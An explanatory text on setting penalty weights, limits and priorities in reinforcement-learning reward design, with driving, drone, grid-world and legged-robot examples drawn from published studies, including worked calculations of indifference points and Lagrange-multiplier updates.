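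A drone experiment is an extreme case because the agent can in theory avoid the penalty without doing worse at the task. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. The reward includes a penalty for the size of each correction. If the agent proposes the safe action itself, the drone moves the same way and the agent avoids the penalty, so the best policy is the same for any positive weight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that in practice the weight still affects the controller, and that training may not produce one that always proposes safe actions.

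Adding objectives makes working weights harder to find, even when the objectives do not interact. If one third of the trial values worked for each of three weights, independently of the others, one in 27 combinations would work. At that rate, Roy and colleagues would have found about 13 good combinations out of 343. They found none, so the three requirements probably interfered with one another, or three million steps were too few. Their pass marks were also strict. An agent that stayed off lava 98% of the time failed, although a designer might have been happy with it.

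Weights are also fragile when an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing. Each added penalty lowers the total reward of any policy that sometimes incurs it, while the total for inaction can stay at zero. In the button task, agents with an effort penalty and a bonus but no distance penalty did not move at all. The distance penalty discourages this because it continues for as long as the finger stays away from the button. When the effort penalty was heavy, however, some agents still left the arm hanging or held it out without reaching for a button. Roy and colleagues saw a similar problem even with weights that adjusted automatically, as one version of their agent met all five requirements but never learned to reach the goal.

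One wrong action can make the skidding car impossible to control, so a slightly different policy can have a very different success rate. A low penalty for inaction cannot explain this fragility, because doing nothing leads to a spin or a crash.

The weights also have less influence if the system can choose only from a fixed list. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) describes a planner that generates candidate paths for a car and scores them on distance from other road users, progress and comfort. It does not train a new policy for each set of weights. Comfort is either 0 or 1. If progress also stays between 0 and 1, a comfort weight larger than the progress weight ranks every comfortable path above every uncomfortable one with the same distance score, and increasing the comfort weight tenfold would not change the order of those paths. A large enough comfort weight could still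 outweigh the penalty for a collision, so this design also needs a test at extreme values.

### Starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it

Some designers may prefer to start with a penalty weight that is too cautious and reduce it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed attainable utility preservation, a penalty for side effects, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). It compares each action with doing nothing and penalises the agent for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. A robot that breaks a vase, for instance, can no longer achieve goals that involve the vase. The proposed procedure is to start with a weight so heavy that the agent does almost nothing, then lower it step by step until the agent is useful.

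If training is exact, lowering the weight on any penalty can only leave the penalised quantity the same or raise it. A designer who starts with a high weight and gradually lowers it therefore gets policies in order of increasing harm, and can stop at the first useful one.

In the car example with w_c = 1, Parked is the best policy for any safety weight above 8. Suppose the designer starts at 16 and halves the weight each time. At 8, Parked and Cautious tie, and at 4, Cautious is best. The designer now has a moving car with a safety cost of 0.5 and never had to train Fast, which has a safety cost of 4.

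If the designer needs a goal return of at least 7, Cautious falls short. It is still the best policy at a weight of 2, but at a weight of 1, Fast and Smooth tie for best, and training may return either. Smooth is the safer of the two, but it is the sole best policy only at weights between 1 and 4/3, and halving the weight from 2 to 1 skips that interval. To find that interval, the designer has to go back and try weights between 1 and 2.

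Changing the weight in smaller steps does not help if there is no intermediate policy between inaction and a harmful policy. If Fast were the only alternative to staying parked, the safety cost would jump from 0 to 4 as the weight fell below 2, and the first useful policy would also be the most dangerous.

Training can also get stuck. If each run continues from the previous policy, an agent that has learned to stay still may rarely try anything else, so it stays still even after the weight is low enough to make moving worthwhile. The designer might keep lowering the weight until the agent suddenly moves, by which time the penalty is much too light. Training from scratch at each weight avoids inheriting the inactive policy, but it takes more compute, and a heavy penalty can still discourage exploration early in the run.

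The procedure also depends on inaction being safe and on the penalty covering the harms that matter. A car that stops on a motorway or does nothing in a skid is in danger. If the penalty leaves out some kind of harm, that harm can occur even at the heaviest weight. The designer therefore has to inspect each policy for damage as well as usefulness before lowering the weight again.

Selder and colleagues give the opposite advice, to begin without an effort penalty, and so does the earlier suggestion from Knox and colleagues to train with a low collision weight and raise it later. Both approaches make sense in simulation, where a bad trial policy harms nobody and the greater risk is an agent that never learns the task. On a physical machine, the first policies need to be safe. A safety filter can help there by blocking dangerous actions even when the penalty is light. But the filter that Pizarro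 Bejarano and colleagues used predicts the drone's motion from a model, and its guarantee holds only while the model's errors stay within the limits the designers assumed.

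## Checking whether the weights say what was meant

In a sweep, the designer judges weights by the policies that training produces. If a car drives badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. The designer can test the reward without training anything, because the formula gives a return for any drive described step by step. To do this, the designer describes a few drives, calculates their returns and compares the returns with people's judgement of the drives.

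Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a definite fault, while failing any of the other three is only a warning. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. They submitted the survey in January 2022, so it covers only earlier research. The two checks most relevant to penalty weights need only arithmetic.

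### Ranking clear cases

People find it hard to give drives consistent scores, but they can often say which of two drives is better. The simplest check is to compare the returns of two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward has a fault. The more strongly people prefer the better drive, the more serious the fault is.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume everyone concerned would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

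Some published driving rewards penalise collisions very little compared with what they give for progress. In one, a car driving at 5 metres per second gains 5 points every tenth of a second, minus a time penalty of 0.1, so it makes up for the 10-point collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point and driving fully onto the pavement subtracts 2, but the worst possible collision damage subtracts only 0.00002. A car trained on such a reward may still learn to avoid most crashes, because a crash also ends the drive and forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The small penalty matters when the road is so dangerous that the car should not set out at all.

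One pair of drives tests only one trade-off, so a designer needs several pairs. For the car in the running example, one pair could compare a drive with a near-collision and no hard jolts to one with ten hard jolts and no near-collision. Other pairs can reveal missing terms. If two drives differ only in something people care about, such as how much they frighten the passengers, their returns should differ too. Knox and colleagues found that all ten rewards left out at least one concern that a driving reward needs, though they call their count highly subjective.

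The same comparison helps after training. If the trained car does something odd, the designer can write out one of its drives, change as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and calculate both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour, but if it has the lower return, training probably missed a better policy. In one of the surveyed papers, cars in a racing game kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line, and they were rewarded for staying there.

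### The indifference point

A reward can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. On real roads, the choice is between staying parked and a drive that will probably succeed but might end in a crash. Let G be the return of a whole drive and p the probability of success. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash = G_parked

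The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance that people can compare with accident statistics. For every crash there are p / (1 − p) completed trips, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a completed 10 km trip has a return of 100, staying parked 0, and a drive that crashes halfway −100. Then p is 0.5, which means one completed trip for every crash. Those two trips cover 15 km in total, so under this reward a car that crashes once every 16 km has a higher expected return from driving than from staying parked.

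If the designer wants at least 800,000 km per collision, there must be about 80,000 completed trips for every crash. One crash has to cancel the returns from all those trips, so its return must be about −8 million.

These figures are returns for whole drives, not penalties. If the car earns its 100 points gradually and crashes halfway, it already has 50 points, so a return of −100 requires a collision penalty of 150.

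Staying parked does not always have a return of zero either. One reward in the survey, for crossing road junctions, subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, adds 1 for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision. Suppose a crossing takes 10 seconds and any crash happens halfway. A car that stays parked until a 20-second time limit has a return of −1, which puts the indifference point at about six successful crossings per crash. The designers set the limit at 60 seconds for junctions with a blocked view, so a parked car there has a return of −3 and the indifference point falls to about two crossings per crash. This means that where the view is blocked, a car can crash more often and still get a higher return than by staying parked.

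None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could score required safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. They estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. The strictest reward was LeTS-Drive's, whose penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10 metres per second equals 28 hours of driving time. Even under that reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. Under the seven rewards that failed the ranking check, any crash rate is acceptable, because a car that crashes halfway through every trip still scores above a parked one.

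Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human drivers is rough. One of the nine rewards was also for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But errors in the accident statistics are too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

The survey's calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. In the invented example, suppose the trip takes 600 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and the crash return of −8 million comes from a penalty at step 300. If the car receives its 100 points on arrival, discounting shrinks them about 20 times as much as it shrinks the penalty, and the indifference point rises from 800,000 km to about 16 million km per collision. If the car earns the points steadily along the way, the indifference point falls to about 240,000 km. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*,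 Knox treats discounting as a separate cause of misaligned rewards. A designer should calculate the indifference point with and without discounting.

### Can an agent learn from so large a penalty?

With a crash return of −8 million, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that designers should separate the true reward, which defines what each outcome is worth, from temporary aids that make training easier, such as the good starting policy or rising collision weight mentioned earlier. They also argue that no single low weight would solve the problem. Whether a collision penalty discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car drives at that moment, so the useful penalty changes during training even though what a crash is worth stays the same.

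Some training aids leave the best policy unchanged even if the designer never removes them. The best-known, potential-based shaping, adds a bonus at every step of

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is the designer's estimate of how promising a state is, such as the negative of the distance still to go. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the value for the starting state, provided Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. All drives from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their order stays the same.

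Thirteen of the 19 papers in the survey by Knox and colleagues clearly rewarded outcomes as well as behaviour that the designers thought would help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used such training aids, and none of the eight separated the aids from the true reward or gave a reason to think that they were harmless.

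The reply explains how training could begin, but not whether it would succeed once the collision weight reached its full value. By then crashes would be rare, so the agent would have few to learn from. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that agents can learn in practice from a reward that passes their main checks.

The true reward is useful for evaluating a policy even if the designer trains it with a much smaller penalty. Suppose a finished policy crashes on one trip in 1,000. With the training crash return of −100, its average return is 99.8, which looks excellent. With the true crash return of −8 million, the average is about −7,900, far below the return of zero for staying parked, so the car is not ready for the road.

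### Weights that suit only one training setup

Trial and error, which all eight driving teams described to Knox and colleagues, is also common outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. A designer who tunes this way keeps the weights that worked with one algorithm, one discount factor and one length of training run. Those weights may overfit to that setup and work badly in another.

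Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

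They trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the total number of steps without hunger during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far the agent adjusts after each experience) and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12.

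In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The highest was between PPO and A2C, which belong to the same family. For both, the best reward function gave one point for every step without hunger.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, since ten runs give an imprecise average and many of the functions may have performed almost equally well. The most extreme reversals are better established, because Booth and colleagues repeated them. One reward function gave −1 in every state except the best one, which earned 0.1. Across 1,000 further runs, it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. In the original ten runs, another function averaged 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 with a second. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000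 and 15,000, so the difference was real, but selecting the most extreme case had exaggerated it.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward of one point for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

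Many of the resulting rewards did not describe the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 had the right best policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking of single moments looks reasonable, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent then collects 0.3 at almost every step and avoids the long, thirsty walks back from the food.

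Most participants (83%) set their numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer who calculated the return of an agent that never leaves the water would have found the error quickly.

Overfitting was also common. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They retested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. This definition of overfitting is generous because it does not require the submitted reward to have done better in the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may just have chosen badly.

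The grid world is a single, very simple task with a clear measure of success, which makes overfitting easy to detect. Designers often have no such measure in driving, so overfitting is harder to notice there, though this doesn't show that it is equally common in driving.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues recommend the same separation for large collision penalties. Designers can tune the training version by trial and error, but this justifies changing the statement of the task only if the agent's behaviour has made them realise that the original goal was wrong. After a weight sweep, they can test for overfitting by retraining the agent with the best weights under another algorithm or discount factor and judging the results by the fixed statement of the task.

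### Scoring agreement with people's rankings

A single pair of drives gives only a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many comparisons into one score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. (A trajectory is the full record of one episode, such as one drive.) A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

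coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This coefficient is a version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change it, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions.

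In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, has an expected return of 4. The gamble ranks above the parked car by return, but most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

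To test whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger and thirst task. Participants had to pick the function that best matched a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert. When they saw only the reward functions, 65% of the time they picked the one that led to better policies. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time and found the work less demanding.

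The study's design favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that the researchers later used to judge the policies. A reward that matched the ranking was therefore likely to do well. Real experts are less consistent, and the study did not count the time they would need to rank the trajectories.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the new returns for each pair, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of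 the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group.

With so few people, the averages hide a lot. The table lists all 11 participants in order of their final coefficient.

| Final coefficient | Participant saw it | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
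| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The four lowest coefficients all coincided with complete failure, so a low coefficient is a good reason to revise the weights before training. For coefficients above 0.61, the landing rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

One reason is that the coefficient does not measure how hard a reward is to learn from. The participant with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward fits the goal well, but an agent that has never landed safely receives no reward to learn from. The participants with 0.62 and 0.68 chose the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The one with 0.68 also penalised engine use at every step and tilting ten times as heavily, and the agent trained with those weights never reached the pad.

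The tool did not save much labour either. Participants with the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. This result led Muslimani and colleagues to try learning the weights directly from the rankings.

The score also depends on the trajectories in the set. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the highest return, and nobody may have thought to include that behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that clearly differ from one another, and found that 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same scores as 1,200 in their small grid. A complex task may need many more. If the person's rankings don't reflect what they want, a high coefficient will mislead the designer.

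The coefficient counts only the order of each pair, so it can also be perfect when the exchange rate is dangerous. In the driving example, changing the return for a crash from −50 to −100 lowers the expected return of the gamble to −1, just below that of the parked car. All six pairs now agree, and the coefficient is 1. But the indifference point is only ten successful trips per crash, so this reward still favors driving over staying parked for a car that crashes on one trip in 12.

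## Replacing weights with limits or an order of priority

The checks in the previous section can show that a weight is wrong, but the designer still has to find a better one. A designer who can't say how many hard jolts are as bad as one near-collision may still know how many near-collisions are too many, and can set that number as a limit. If the designer is sure only that safety matters more than comfort, they can rank the two. Both approaches still contain an exchange rate between the objectives, though it is easy to overlook without explicit weights.

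### Maximising one return within limits

A constrained problem has one return to maximise and a limit on each penalty:

maximise R, subject to C_k ≤ d_k for every constraint k

R is the expected return from the main reward, C_k is the expected total of penalty k, and d_k is the limit on that total. In the car example, suppose R is the goal return minus discomfort, which keeps the comfort weight at 1, and the limit on the safety penalty is 1.2. Fast and Smooth both exceed the limit. Cautious meets it with an R of 4. If the car uses Cautious on about 53% of drives and Smooth on the rest, the expected safety penalty is 1.2 and R rises to 4.93. The best mixture of Fast and Cautious within the limit has an R of only 4.8.

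A common way to solve such problems is to let the algorithm adjust a weight during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For the car, the steps are:

1. Start with a value for λ, such as zero.
2. Train the policy on the main reward minus λ × safety cost.
3. Measure the policy's average safety cost.
4. Add K × (measured cost − limit) to λ, where K is a small step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
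5. Return to step 2.

The table shows the first ten rounds with K = 0.1, assuming that each round finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Cost minus limit | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 0.28, 0.56, 0.84 | Fast | 2.8 | +0.28 |
| 5 to 7 | 1.12, 1.20, 1.28 | Smooth | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| 8 | 1.36 | Cautious | −0.7 | −0.07 |
| 9 | 1.29 | Smooth | 0.8 | +0.08 |
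| 10 | 1.37 | Cautious | −0.7 | −0.07 |

From then on, the multiplier stays close to 4/3, the breakpoint between Smooth and Cautious. Each round of Smooth raises it by 0.08 and each round of Cautious lowers it by 0.07. These changes cancel out when 8 of every 15 rounds are Cautious, which matches Cautious's 53% share of the best mixture.

As with Fast and Smooth earlier, no fixed weight selects this mixture, because all mixtures score the same at the breakpoint. Keeping only the policy from the last round also fails, because Smooth's safety cost of 2 is well over the limit and Cautious earns less return than the limit allows. The designer has to save both policies and choose between them at random, or train a policy that randomises its own actions.

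The method also misses policies where the Pareto front curves inward, because every round trains on a weighted sum. Suppose the limit is 3 and the car must drive the same way every time. Steady, the fourth policy from the earlier example, would be the best choice, with an R of 6.5 against 6 for Smooth. But the algorithm would alternate between Fast and Smooth and never train Steady.

Mixtures also matter for the reward hypothesis, the idea that every task amounts to maximising a single number. Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, whereas a constrained problem may not. Under any single reward, the expected return of the 53/47 mixture is a weighted average of the returns of Smooth and Cautious, so no single reward could make the mixture strictly better than both. This counts against the hypothesis only if somebody really wants the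 mixture, and a designer who chose 1.2 as a rough guard against reckless driving may not. Roy and colleagues leave the question open, but point out that even if a suitable reward exists, it may be too complicated for a person to write.

### Keeping the multiplier from swinging

In deep reinforcement learning, a policy changes gradually, and the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier is therefore highest when the cost reaches the limit, and it pushes the cost far below the limit. The multiplier then falls, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

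Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a known fault of controllers that respond only to accumulated past error. They borrowed the standard remedy from control engineering and computed the multiplier from three terms:

λ = K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂, or zero if this is negative

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of those differences (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The first term reacts to a violation immediately and fades as the cost comes down. The third term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The running total is still necessary because only that term can keep the multiplier above zero once the cost has settled at the limit.

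Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots cross an arena full of hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost swung or overshot in most tasks. Adding the first term removed most swings while returns stayed high. A large K_I without that term also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns were lower.

If the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe, the running total can grow too fast. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a moving average. This keeps the multiplier from building up, but once the cost settles at the limit, the average shrinks to zero and so does the multiplier. In a task where the limit lowers the achievable reward, the cost would therefore have to stay slightly above the limit to keep the multiplier positive.

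These methods replace a penalty weight with several controller settings, which Stooke and colleagues tuned by hand. The right settings depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the multiplier must too, and the old step sizes will be too small. Stooke and colleagues largely solved this by rescaling the cost's effect on each update to match the reward's effect. Learning was then almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

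### Requirements as rates

Roy and colleagues found that none of the 343 weight combinations worked for three requirements in their video-game arena. They instead treated each requirement as a yes-or-no event and limited how often the agent could break it. For example, the agent could be on lava in at most 1% of steps. Unlike an arbitrary penalty total, this rate always lies between 0 and 1, so the designer knows the range of possible limits in advance.

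Roy and colleagues give every step equal weight in the average, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. But the rate can fall without any reduction in harm if the agent takes longer. An agent that spends six steps on lava during a 300-step trip has a rate of 2% and breaks the limit. If it takes 600 steps with the same six on lava, its rate is 1% and it meets the limit. When each violation does damage, a limit on violations per trip is safer.

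A requirement that the agent can't yet meet causes a different problem, because its multiplier keeps growing. To show this, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, learning became unstable and performance collapsed. They avoided this by making the multipliers shares of a fixed total:

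λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + sum of exp(z) over all constraints)

The number z_k rises while the agent breaks requirement k and falls while the agent meets it. The term with a_0 reserves a share for the main reward. This limits the size of each training update, but the exchange rate can still become extreme because the main reward's share can shrink nearly to zero.

Because the agent met all five requirements but ignored the goal, Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, which required success at the main task in 99% of episodes. Success is rare early in training, so they also used this constraint's multiplier as the weight on the main reward whenever the multiplier exceeded the reward's own share. This let the agent learn from the small rewards for moving towards the goal. It then reached the goal and met all five requirements, and it learned the main task faster than with the success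 constraint alone.

These results are averages over five seeds. The method also worked with four requirements on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, where training took up to 50 million steps. The designer no longer had to search for weights, but had to choose a limit for each requirement and a success rate for the goal. The stricter the success rate, the longer the goal keeps its high priority before the other requirements take precedence.

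### Evidence from legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that rewards for legged robots often have ten or more terms and can take months to tune. They kept only three reward terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into limits. Some limits apply to the probability of an event, such as the robot's trunk touching the ground, and others to an average, such as how fast the feet slide.

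Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in simulation, then ran them on real terrain. To move from one robot to another, they retuned only the weight on torque, after scaling it by the robot's mass. They found that weight for the first robot by trial and error, and an engineer also has to choose limits for about ten constraints. But many of those limits, such as lifting the feet at least 0.1 metres, are in familiar units, and the joint limits can come from the robot's description file.

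Limits of zero were hard to meet because the robots' movements and surroundings vary at random. Kim and colleagues therefore allowed a small probability of events they would rather have ruled out.

Their algorithm has no multipliers. For each constraint, it adds the following term to the quantity it maximises:

log(d_k − C_k) / t

The term falls more steeply as the cost C_k approaches the limit d_k, and t controls the steepness. Its slope acts as a penalty weight of 1 / (t × (d_k − C_k)), so halving the distance to the limit doubles the weight. The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, as it usually does at the start of training. The algorithm then temporarily raises the limit to C_k + α × d_k, where α is another setting.

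While the cost is over the intended limit, the weight at the start of each update is then always 1 / (t × α × d_k), ignoring the algorithm's own normalisation. The designer has in effect set a penalty weight by choosing t and α. If this weight is too small, the cost could in principle stay above the intended limit, so the designer has to check the finished controller against the original limits.

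Constraints may not keep a legged robot within its limits during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) found that both ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning repeatedly broke the limits while learning, possibly because of exploration. The paper's own method, which adapts the reward weights during training, had almost no violations with a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, because Kim and colleagues trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage. A robot that learns in the real world needs to meet the limits throughout training.

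### Are limits easier to state than weights?

A clear advantage of limits is that they keep their meaning when other weights change. If the designer of the car doubles the comfort weight, the breakpoints for the safety weight move, but a limit of 1.2 near-collisions per drive still means the same thing. A limit may also come from outside the project, such as from a motor's specifications or a safety rule.

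Other limits are hard to guess. Roy and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2020), who first had to train an agent without limits to find the normal range of the quantity they wanted to limit. Limiting how often a yes-or-no event happens avoids this step, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should stay off lava 99% or 99.9% of the time.

A limit also implies an exchange rate, but the designer doesn't see that rate when choosing the limit. Here are four limits for the car, which can also stay parked.

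| Limit on safety cost | Best policy or mixture | Goal minus discomfort | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fast | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% Fast, 50% Smooth | 7 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 53% Cautious, 47% Smooth | 4.93 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 80% Cautious, 20% Parked | 3.2 | 8 |

The multiplier, which economists call a shadow price, is the amount of main return the car would gain if the limit were one unit looser, as long as the same two policies remain the best ones to mix. Tightening the limit from 1.2 to 0.4 raises the multiplier sixfold and keeps the car parked on one drive in five. A designer who thinks this change is modest may accept the same trade-off as a safety weight of 8, even if they would never have chosen that weight.

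After training, the designer can read the multiplier as an exchange rate between the constrained quantity and the main reward, and judge whether it is reasonable. With Roy and colleagues' normalised multipliers, that rate is the constraint's multiplier divided by the weight on the main reward. If the rate looks unreasonable, the designer should reconsider the limit.

Limits also don't reward a policy for doing better than required. Fast, with an R of 8 and a safety cost of 4, meets a limit of 5. Suppose another policy had an R of 7.9 and a safety cost of 1. Almost anyone would choose the second policy, but the constrained problem selects Fast. Even a safety weight of 0.04 would reverse that choice, so it makes sense to keep a small penalty in the reward alongside the limit. Kim and colleagues both limited and penalised torque.

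A limit may also be impossible to meet. If the car could not stay parked, no mixture of its policies would have a safety cost below 0.5. With a limit of 0.4, the multiplier would then rise forever. The designer may not be able to tell whether the limit is infeasible or training needs more time, but can check by training a policy on safety alone. If that policy also misses the limit after long training, the limit is probably too strict for the task or the algorithm.

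A limit on an average allows bad individual drives. The 53/47 mixture meets the limit of 1.2, but on the 47% of drives that use Smooth, the expected safety cost is 2. If every drive has to be safe, the designer can limit the share of drives whose safety cost exceeds 1.2.

Roy (2024), who developed the constraint method in the arena, concludes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no universal solution and that designers have to choose tools to suit each application.

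### Strict priority

A designer who has neither weights nor limits may still be able to rank the objectives by importance. A lexicographic ordering compares policies one objective at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If the order is safety, goal return, then comfort, the safer policy ranks higher, however small the difference in safety. Goal return matters only when two policies are equally safe, and comfort matters only when their goal returns are also equal.

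Parked then ranks first, followed by Cautious, Smooth and Fast. With only a few policies, a large enough weight gives the same result, as any safety weight above 8 does here. With a continuous range of policies, exact ties on safety are rare, so lower-priority objectives rarely have any influence.

The main objection is that a strict order rules out every trade, however favourable. Suppose a new policy had a safety cost of 0.51, a goal return of 10 and no discomfort. Cautious would still rank above it because its safety cost is lower by one hundredth of a near-collision. Driving always carries some risk, so an order with safety first would never let a car leave its parking space.

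Defenders of strict priority can reply that some trades are unacceptable. Berducci and colleagues treat a collision as spoiling the whole episode, and few people would accept a crash in return for smoother steering. This argument is convincing when the outcomes are certain, but a designer chooses between policies that each have some probability of a crash, and people accept a small risk of crashing whenever they drive to work.

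Another reply is to add thresholds, so that the designer treats all policies with a safety cost of, say, 2 or less as equally safe and compares them on the goal. Smooth, Cautious and Parked all meet this threshold, and Smooth has the highest goal return, at 7. The designer can set a second threshold on the goal and use comfort to choose among policies that make enough progress. Thresholds let the lower-priority objectives affect the choice, so the car no longer stays parked. They also bring back the difficulties of limits, since a policy with a safety cost of 2.01 loses to one with a cost of 2, however much better it is on the other objectives.

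The remaining option, used by the two methods below, is to soften the order so that lower-ranked objectives count for less but still have some influence. Ranking objectives is not new to reinforcement learning. Berducci and colleagues cite earlier work that does so, including a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári.

### Comfort that depends on safety and the goal

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, the method of Berducci and colleagues, multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of all the requirements in more important classes. For the car on the walled track, the potential of a state is

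Ψ = S + S × G + S × G × (C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 + C_5)

S is 1 if the car is not touching a wall and 0 if it is. G is the share of the lap completed. Each comfort score is 1 if the car meets the requirement and falls towards 0 as the violation gets worse. At every step, the agent receives

base reward + Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state)

where the base reward is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise.

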